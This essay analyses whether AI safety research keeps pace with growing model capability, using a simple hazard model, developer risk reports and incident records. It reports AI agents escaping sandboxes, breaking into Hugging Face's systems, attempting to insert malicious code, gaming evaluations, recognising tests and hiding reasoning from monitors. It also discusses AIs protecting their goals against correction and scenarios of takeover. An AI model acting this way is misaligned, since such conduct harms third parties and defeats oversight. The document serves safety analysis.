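Fixing faults makes one model safer, but its developer soon builds a more capable model that could do more damage. The total risk stays small only if people can remove enough of that added danger with *safety knowledge*, the methods and findings that make present and later models less hazardous. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that progress on alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence".

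### A simple model

Suppose each generation would be g times as dangerous as the last under the same safeguards, and that learning between the two removes a share s of the danger. Each hazard is then the previous one times the ratio

r = g × (1 − s).

If danger doubles each generation and learning removes 60 percent of it, the ratio is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the hazard shrinks by a fifth each generation. If learning removes only 40 percent, the ratio is 1.2, and the hazard grows by a fifth. The table assumes this doubling and a hazard of 1 percent in the first generation.

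| Share removed | Ratio | Hazard of the tenth generation | Total risk after 10 generations | After 20 | Over all generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.8 | 0.13 percent | 4.4 percent | 4.8 percent | 4.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 1 | 1 percent | 9.6 percent | 18 percent | certain |
| 40 percent | 1.2 | 5.2 percent | 23 percent | 87 percent | certain |

If danger grows by a factor of g with each generation, learning must remove at least 1 − 1/g of it to keep the hazard from rising. That is half if danger doubles, two thirds if it triples and nine tenths if it grows tenfold. Near this threshold, small differences in learning have a large effect on total risk. If danger doubles, the total risk over all generations is 39 percent when learning removes 51 percent of the danger, and about 5 percent when it removes 60 percent.

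Dependence on safeguards can also grow unnoticed while the hazard falls. After nine doublings, the tenth generation would be 512 times as dangerous as the first under the original safeguards, and catastrophe would be about 99 percent likely. In the top row of the table, its hazard is only 0.13 percent because nine rounds of learning have improved the safeguards.

The share of the hazard removed might not stay constant, since developers may find the easiest improvements first. Suppose it starts at 60 percent and drops by two percentage points each generation. The hazard falls from 1 percent to 0.52 percent by the sixth generation, which would look like success, but by the thirteenth it is higher than at the start.

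### How developers learn

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a detailed example of learning from a model in use. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that can work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, including getting around limits on its access to outside systems. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and everything they missed was low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over the following weeks.

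This is good evidence that developers can remove faults they have already seen, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, because the replay used situations that had already gone wrong.

Incident reports can spread safety lessons beyond one company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company first supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and report critical incidents so that lawmakers could use the evidence to write rules for risks that had actually appeared. Fixed lists of requirements had worked badly in Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules. Amodei warns that minor requirements can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort while the list misses some of the biggest risks. That favors learning from incidents over planning everything in advance, but it also suggests that people are poor at predicting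 which lessons the next generation of models will require.

Some safety research carries over from one model generation to the next. One of Pachocki's examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI tries not to train models on how that reasoning looks, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. The method became possible only because of advances in reasoning models, so safety knowledge depends partly on progress in the capabilities it has to keep up with.

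Safety knowledge can also go out of date. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages that developers have to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning out. In the simple model, if the decline of an old method raises the hazard by 50%, a ratio of 0.8 becomes 1.2.

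The main hope is that AI systems will do much of the safety research themselves. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) reports that AI-written critiques have helped people notice flaws in models' work, and that OpenAI has used o1's reasoning abilities to improve the model's own alignment. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up capability research, safety work could remove a larger share of the danger as the danger grows.

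Safety learning may not speed up as much as capabilities do. OpenAI says safety is harder to measure than skills such as solving math problems, and therefore harder to optimize. Pachocki likewise says current training methods improve easily measured capabilities faster than others. A misaligned system could also do safety research badly on purpose, and the people checking its work might not notice.

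Safety research takes time even when it is automated. In an essay on restraining AI development, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues that every stage must leave enough time to make the next one safe, whether humans or AIs do the work. Suppose learning removes 60 percent of the danger in the six months between two generations. At the same monthly rate, a three-month gap would remove only 37 percent. If danger still doubled with each generation, the ratio of one generation's risk to the previous one's would rise from 0.8 to 1.26.

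### The case for gradual release

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive as a sudden leap, and it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. By 2025 it saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers learn to make each system safe by studying the one before it. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

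The simple model shows why small steps could help. Suppose a developer makes an advance that quadruples the hazard, then gets one round of learning that removes 60 percent of it. The hazard ends at 1.6 times its old value. If the developer instead takes two steps that each double the hazard, with a round of learning after each, it falls to 0.64 times its old value. This assumes that a small step teaches as much as a large one. Dividing an advance into smaller releases would not lower the hazard without learning between them.

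The argument supports small steps in capability more strongly than it supports wide release. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model through limited use by its own staff, without exposing the public. Wide release reveals more kinds of use, but it also increases exposure, and once other people can download a model, its developer can't withdraw it. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

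Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that OpenAI's post subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This matters because a developer that learns through release has to be willing to stop before the evidence is complete. In an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI accepted that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and said it would then change its plans significantly. It is hard to say in advance what would show such a shift.

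In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing down to work on alignment made little sense in 2023, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares alignment research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and argues that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. In the simple model, this means that a month of research now removes a larger share of the danger than it did three years ago.

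The comparison with bacteria could also support the opposing view. If studying the models of 2023 revealed so little about those of 2026, studying today's models might reveal equally little about those of 2029. A plausible reply is that today's models already show the traits that matter, such as deception and the pursuit of goals over long periods, and that a stronger model would have more of the same. But Amodei doesn't measure how much more productive the research has become. He also says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. If that means danger triples with each generation instead of doubling, it would still grow 1.2-fold per generation even if safety learning removed 60 percent of it.

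### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that learning from weaker models is likely to fail when it matters most. In a passage quoted in a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they reason that developers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the alignment must still hold after that point, under different conditions. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allows that people might solve alignment if they had a hundred years and could keep trying, but he argues that a failure on the first critical try would leave nobody able to try again.

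The simple model can represent this worry. Suppose the tenth generation is the first that could take control, and nine rounds of learning have brought its hazard down to 0.13 percent. Each round that fails to carry over makes the hazard 2.5 times as high, but the earlier record would look the same however many fail. The hazard is about 2 percent if three of the nine fail, 28 percent if six fail, and 99 percent if all nine fail.

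Commenters on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability, or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) point out that the dispute is about whether people can learn *enough* from weaker models, though critics sometimes respond as if he had denied that people can learn anything from them. The essay's examples include the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War. France had learned from that war, but not enough to stop the German invasion of 1940, and it could not try again. Another commenter replies that Germany also had only one try, and its attack succeeded. Having only one chance doesn't show that failure is likely, although it does make failure more serious.

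Carlsmith makes a similar point in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). People sometimes get complex things right on the first try, as with the moon landing, by practicing in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. For AI, this approach depends on weaker models being similar enough to the first one that could take over. The alignment researcher Sam Marks, quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, is hopeful because models may start deceiving people before they can do it well. An AI might also attempt a takeover with only a small chance of success because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. Either would give developers a warning, but a model that could take over with near certainty would still be in a new situation.

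Carlsmith also questions whether there has to be one decisive moment. A single AI might never be able to overpower everyone else if power stays widely spread and defenses keep improving. But those defenses would probably include other AI systems, which might be able to take control if they coordinated. Many AIs could also take power separately, without a shared plan. If this took years, people would have time to notice and correct the early cases, so learning could continue during the dangerous period, but they would have little chance to do so if it happened within days.

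Some researchers have become more optimistic as models have advanced. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. The estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so it reflects a belief that the problem is easier than it looked rather than a forecast that safety learning will keep up with capability. The article still argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

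A useful test would be to develop a safety method on weak models and apply it unchanged to much stronger ones. If it still worked across several large jumps in capability, that would favor those who expect safety lessons to transfer. The result would favor Yudkowsky and Soares if the method worked only when the stronger models seemed to believe that people were watching. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gives mixed evidence on whether lessons transfer. Pachocki says that OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but did other things that went against the spirit of the values they had learned in other settings. No such test can fully settle the matter, because nobody can safely rehearse the final step to a model that could take over.

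### Do safety and danger take turns?

In Cappelen and colleagues' equilibrium fluctuation argument, the danger comes from repeated intervals in which a new capability has outpaced the existing safeguards. They don't assume that one critical moment decides the outcome.

Suppose the hazard is usually 0.1 percent per generation, but every fifth generation has a new capability that raises it to 3 percent. Over 50 generations, the total risk is 29 percent, compared with about 5 percent if the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent.

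However, uneven progress alone does not make catastrophe certain. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent, then alternately grows by half and shrinks by half, to 1.5 percent, 0.75 percent, 1.125 percent and so on. The hazard keeps rising in every other generation, yet the total risk over all generations stays just under 10 percent, because each peak is a quarter lower than the one before.

The peaks might well stay high, because the same lapse does more damage when the model is more capable. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. But some safeguards do not require anyone to foresee the next fault, such as limiting access to a new model, watching it closely and keeping the ability to shut it down. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model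 fits both views, since a new capability outran the existing tests, but the company closed the gap before it expanded access.

To tell which view is right, developers could record how long each new kind of failure lasted before they fixed it, and the worst harm the model could have done in that time. If both keep shrinking, safety learning is outpacing capability. If fixes take just as long while the possible harm grows, Cappelen and colleagues are probably right. Average rates of misbehavior can't settle this, because they can fall while the peaks stay high.

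### Will developers spend safety on power?

Developers choose how far to push each new AI system, but the simple model treats the growth of danger as fixed. Cappelen and colleagues expect developers to keep trading a little control for more power. They conclude that there is no equilibrium for safe AI, and that developers would not stop even at perfectly safe systems. The same is true of AI that is indifferent to people. If such a system left Earth without harming anyone, companies would go back to work on one they could use.

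If developers use safety gains to build more dangerous models, that is a more serious problem than a shortage of safety research, because better research would not solve it. Suppose developers accept a 1 percent hazard per generation. If learning removes 60 percent of the danger, each model can be 2.5 times as dangerous as the last before the new safeguards are applied. If it removes 80 percent, each can be five times as dangerous. The hazard stays at 1 percent in both cases, so better safety research only speeds up the growth of capability, and catastrophe is still certain eventually if new generations continue indefinitely.

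As evidence, Cappelen and colleagues point out that developers have repeatedly moved on from systems with almost no chance of causing serious harm. But developers had little reason to stop at those systems, so this is weak evidence of how they would act near a real danger. OpenAI did briefly pause its long-running model when problems appeared. Pachocki writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

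People may know about a danger and still not pay to remove it. A commenter on *Irretrievability* writes that at least two people had worked out how Chernobyl's type of reactor could explode in the circumstances in which it later did. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive and relied on rules for the operators instead.

Competition makes restraint harder, but not necessarily impossible. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. Each puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, which could easily outweigh the benefits of winning. Restraint can therefore be stable once both sides expect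 it, though Carlsmith acknowledges that this can break down if one side does not believe in the danger.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and that they can make it very small, though not exactly zero. This is a good objection to treating the ratio as fixed, but it does not refute Cappelen and colleagues, whose claim is about which choices developers will make. The best evidence on that claim would be what companies do when their safeguards improve. It would count against the claim if they let the estimated risk fall and kept it there, even if they lost revenue or a lead over competitors, and it would support the claim if they soon released a stronger model that brought the risk back up to the highest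 level they are willing to accept.

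## What do the records of successive models show?

If safety learning keeps up with capability, newer models should misbehave less. Anthropic's record is a good place to check this because the company has published test results and risk ratings for a series of Claude models. The newest models do far better on one important test, but Anthropic rates the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment higher than it did a year earlier. The 2026 models in the series were, in order, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. From version 5 on, each Mythos model also has a public version called Fable, the same model with stricter safeguards against misuse.

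### Tests repeated across generations

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a model can reach on a computer. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5.2 has a lower tendency to escape.

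The first drop was almost twelvefold and took under four months. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, so weaker capabilities do not explain the drop.

The second drop, of 0.2 percentage points, could easily be noise, because chance alone would usually produce a larger gap even with 1,000 scenarios per model. The three figures therefore show one big improvement followed by no clear change, which is not enough to establish a steady decline. Meanwhile, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked.

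Results on other tests are mixed. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported in February that Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when researchers told it to single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it did worse on surveillance and influence operations. In tests of models working as agents, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 also reports mixed results on standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5.

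Most of these tests concern misuse by people, so they provide less evidence about loss of control than the sandbox test does. They are still a reason not to treat one falling number as a measure of the whole hazard.

### Do newer models recognize the tests?

A model might behave well only because it knows it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

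Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it. Anthropic tried to measure the latter by examining models' internal states during automated audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports how often awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32 percent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35 percent |
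| Opus 5.5 | 36 percent |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43 percent |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because the sandbox results could mean very different things. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when awareness of a test shapes its choices. If that happens in 43 percent of scenarios, its misbehavior rate in the rest is 5.4 percent. If it happens in 96 percent of them, the rate in the rest is 78 percent. The second figure is surely far too high, since a model can suspect a test and carry on as before.

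Even so, the measured test awareness is too small to explain the fall from 39 percent. If Opus 5.5 were as inclined to misbehave as Mythos 5, but behaved perfectly in the 36 percent of cases where awareness shaped its choices, it would still have misbehaved in about 25 percent of scenarios, rather than the 3.3 percent observed. Better training therefore probably explains much of the improvement, unless the sandbox test is much easier to recognize than the audits or the audits miss most of the awareness. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains why newer models behave better.

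Awareness can also make a model behave worse, because it may think that nobody real will get hurt. In an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real. This seems right, since a deployed model could convince itself of the same thing.

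Misbehavior may also be harder to catch in newer models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If models misbehaved as often as before but monitors caught 60 percent of cases instead of 90, recorded cases would fall by a third without any gain in safety.

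### Incidents that affected real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. It is unclear whether to count this as one failure or 700. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

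OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. In UK AISI's July test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The most severe action was an attempt to insert malicious code, which caused no real-world harm according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In all of these Claude incidents, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released models have.

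A count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many times one could have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is unusual in giving such numbers. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds.

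| Incidents | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cases of unauthorized access | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| 3 cases of unauthorized access | 141,000 cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9 runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 runs of AISI's test | about 1 in 5 |

All three rates are for Claude models, and the highest is about 25 million times the lowest. The lowest is so low mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The highest comes from a single difficult task with internet access, and with only 43 runs, the true rate for that task could be from about 11 to 35 percent. To compare generations fairly, developers would have to report how often each model had both the means and a reason to misbehave, and there is no such figure for OpenAI's 19 cases.

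People are also using models more, and for riskier work. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as working more autonomously than any earlier model. If use triples while the rate of misbehavior per session halves, the number of incidents rises by 50 percent. The total risk rises too, because each incident is another chance for something to go badly wrong.

Changes in disclosure also distort the counts. One company's announcement prompted another to look, so part of the surge in reported incidents in the summer of 2026 came from better searching. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming information. A developer that disclosed less would have fewer incidents on record but would not be any safer for it.

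Incidents can take months to discover. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth case, which happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. The newest models therefore tend to have the fewest known incidents. Most of OpenAI's published cases date from May or June, which could mean that later models behaved better or that their failures had not yet been found.

The causes of the incidents are more informative than their number. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model, but had not managed to remove them. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behavior in other companies'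 models, which suggests that the problems are not peculiar to Anthropic's training.

The large drop in the sandbox test came with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released two months after these incidents became public. This is consistent with fast learning from failure, though the timing alone does not establish it.

### Why the risk ratings went up

Anthropic has rated the risk from its models' own misaligned actions since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it very low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) gave nearly the same rating in February, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) qualified that rating in April. The company raised the rating to "low" in August, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. The rating was still "low" in November, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and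 Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Models assessed | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | those in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Bowman and colleagues |
| February 2026 | mainly Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | Anthropic |
| 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | "low" | Anthropic |
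| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | "low" | Axios |
| 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" | Anthropic |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | "low" | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | "low" | Mowshowitz |

In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that posed the highest risk. Both can be true because Anthropic separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a new model makes half as many attempts but each is three times as likely to succeed, the risk rises by 50 percent. Anthropic expected that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would be riskier still, and concluded that it had to speed up its work on safeguards. The simple ratio model describes the same race between learning and capability.

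Anthropic attributed the August increase to a different cause, greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The earlier ratings may have been too low, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the models had become more dangerous since the spring.

Another of the February ratings turned out to be too favorable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that the company downgraded its February rating as a result. The accuracy of such ratings depends on how well the developer knows its own safeguards.

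Small changes in wording are also hard to interpret. The June system card states that the risk "remains" low, although the April rating was "very low", and the September card presents the move from "very low" to "low" as new. Anthropic also changed what it counted as sabotage risk. In February it included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but in April it excluded "honest mistakes". The April rating is worse than the February one even though it covers less in this respect.

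Nobody can add these ratings up across generations, because they are words rather than probabilities. Over twenty generations, the total risk would be about 2 percent if "very low" meant 0.1 percent per generation, and about 18 percent if "low" meant 1 percent. Mowshowitz writes that such judgments are "ultimately \[...\] a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low.

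Outside reviewers have had limited means of checking. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

The case for a low rating rests partly on the record of earlier models. Anthropic argued in April that those models could not have reliably hidden dangerous goals during heavy use, so any such goals would have produced warning signs. But it gave this argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a larger step up in capability than previous releases. It also acknowledged that a model might do nothing suspicious for many months for fear of getting caught, though it considered this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6. A clean record is weaker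 evidence for models that are better at hiding their goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

Public releases are an incomplete list of model generations. Axios describes Model 2 as apparently more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic had no plan to release it. Such a model can still pose a risk inside the company.

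### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

No developer can test a model in every situation it will meet, so good behavior has to extend beyond the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that it sometimes does. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

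Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, because it improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. This is a reason for caution about a fall in any single measure, including the one from the sandbox. If a developer trained its newer models on similar scenarios, their scores could improve greatly while their behavior elsewhere stayed the same. Developers could guard against this by keeping some tests entirely separate from training and checking whether results on those tests also improve.

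Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues identified some methods that generalize, while Lindsey describes what often happens. The 2026 incidents fit Lindsey's description better, because the models still did harm in pursuit of narrow tasks after Anthropic had identified that tendency.

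Anthropic notes in its April assessment that training a new model on an older one's outputs often passes on the older model's tendencies. A fault in one model can therefore reappear in the next, even if nothing else in the new model's training would have produced it.

Some evidence suggests that severe misalignment does not arise easily. When Anthropic's researchers tried to create misaligned models, small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. But they ran these experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says this significantly limits its confidence in the result.

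### From misbehavior rates to a hazard

Anthropic's ratings come closest to measuring the hazard of catastrophe, but they are broader. Anthropic rates the risk of a misaligned action that makes a later disaster more likely, for example by half, which would raise a 2 percent chance to 3 percent. In the February report, "catastrophic" also covers the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", from which people might recover.

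Rates of misbehavior are a less direct measure of catastrophe risk, since nobody can measure how often misbehavior would lead to catastrophe. The rate of sandbox violations fell twelvefold between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5. If each violation had meanwhile become twenty times as likely to lead to irreversible harm, the hazard from these violations would have risen by about 70 percent.

We can infer very little from the absence of a catastrophe so far. Anthropic deployed at least seven new models in 2026 without one. Even if all of them had been capable of causing a catastrophe, this record would rule out only a constant hazard above about 35 percent per model at the usual 5 percent significance level. It favors a hazard of 0.1 percent over one of 5 percent by only about 1.4 to 1, although those hazards imply very different cumulative risks over fifty generations.

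## Does the danger end after a transition or persist?

People can still shut down or replace today's AI models, but the long-run risk depends on what happens once AI systems are more powerful than the people who oversee them. If the danger comes mainly from the transition to that point, humanity faces it once, but if the danger persists, the cumulative risk keeps growing even after a safe transition.

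### State risk and step risk

The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Asteroids are a state risk. A large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because it has an extra year to do so. Bostrom's example of a step risk is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger, and the danger ends once the crossing is complete. Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020).

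The entry calls AI perhaps the clearest step risk. Bostrom writes only that superintelligence might be a step risk if AI surpasses human ability very quickly. The outcome would then depend on how well people had prepared, and perhaps hardly at all on whether the leap took 20 milliseconds or 20 hours. If the same advance takes thirty years, people will run powerful systems they may not fully control throughout that time, so state risk builds up as well.

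The EA Forum also credits Ord with the idea that most of the risk to humanity's future comes from transitions, on the grounds that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be step risks. Nuclear war is one important exception, because it is a human-made danger that recurs every year.

A step can also lead into a more dangerous state. Bostrom imagines a new weapon that gives every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Inventing it might harm nobody. But if a war broke out every 20 years, a catastrophe would more likely than not have happened by the seventh war, after 140 years.

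AI could easily involve both kinds of risk. Suppose the world makes three large advances that each carry a 4 percent risk, and living with the resulting systems adds 0.1 percent a year. Together, the advances carry a risk of about 12 percent. The yearly risk adds up to only 1 percent in the first decade, but after about 120 years its total matches that of the advances and continues to grow.

The distinction between step risk and state risk matters much less if the steps never stop. Releasing a new model every six months, each with a 1 percent step risk, is about as dangerous in the long run as a constant state risk of 2 percent a year. The danger ends only if the dangerous steps stop and the world they lead to is safe.

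### Four shapes the hazard could take

The hazard from AI could follow several paths over time:

- It rises as AI passes human ability, then falls to almost nothing.
- It settles at a constant level, because powerful systems never become perfectly reliable.
- It keeps rising, because each gain in capability adds more danger than new safeguards remove.
- It peaks again and again, because each major new capability brings a dangerous period before safeguards catch up.

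Only the single peak, or repeated peaks that shrink fast enough, leaves any chance of avoiding catastrophe forever.

In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord describes a single broad peak in the combined risk that humanity poses to itself. He compares the period since the invention of the atomic bomb to walking along a narrow ledge above a steep drop, and believes it is the most dangerous period humanity will ever face. In his view, humanity has to get across and then set up lasting protections. This broad peak could still contain several smaller ones from AI, so Ord's view does not imply that AI development has only one dangerous step.

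### Why the gamble might come only once

Two LessWrong readers disagreed about whether the danger ends. One argued that the risk from a highly influential AI is "one-time, not compounding over time". In this reader's view, such an AI might kill everyone, but if it doesn't, people will probably live long and healthy lives.

An AI with almost any goal has an incentive to keep that goal. If its goal is to cure diseases, it can predict that a future version of itself with a different goal would cure fewer of them, so it will try to prevent the change. Its goals would therefore not drift at random from day to day until one version turned against humanity.

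This argument applies equally to bad goals, since an AI whose goals are slightly wrong would have the same reason to protect them, including from people who want to correct them. It is therefore a reason to expect an early and lasting outcome, but not necessarily a good one.

An AI may want its successor to share its goals without being able to ensure that it does. Human developers have the same problem, since they build new models without knowing how to guarantee that the models will share their goals. An AI may be much better at solving this problem, though, and it could refuse to build a successor it does not trust.

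If an aligned AI helps align its successors, the first superintelligence could account for most of the total risk. Suppose it carries a 20 percent risk and each successor carries a tenth of the risk of the one before. The total risk, including the first system's, is about 22 percent, so calling the risk "one-time" is nearly right. If each successor instead carries half the risk of the one before, the total is 35 percent.

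A powerful aligned AI might also guard against rivals. Bostrom argues that if superintelligence led to a single world authority, that authority would remove the risks from wars and technology races. Otherwise, a second developer could build a misaligned system after the first had succeeded, and the world would face the same risk again. The case that risk peaks only once therefore depends on who controls AI as well as on how well one system works.

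### Why the danger might continue

The other reader replied that an AI could make mistakes when it upgrades itself or designs a more advanced system, just as people can, though its mistakes would probably be less obvious. These mistakes could be serious because AI systems might upgrade far more often than human developers release new models. If each upgrade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the system's goals beyond repair, the risk from monthly upgrades reaches 70 percent over a century.

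Bostrom describes a possible check for a system of many agents. The system upgrades a few agents first and lets the others study the results before upgrading the rest. But the reviewers can validate their tests only on agents no more capable than themselves, and must then use those tests on more capable ones. An upgraded agent might also hide its new goals while the others are watching.

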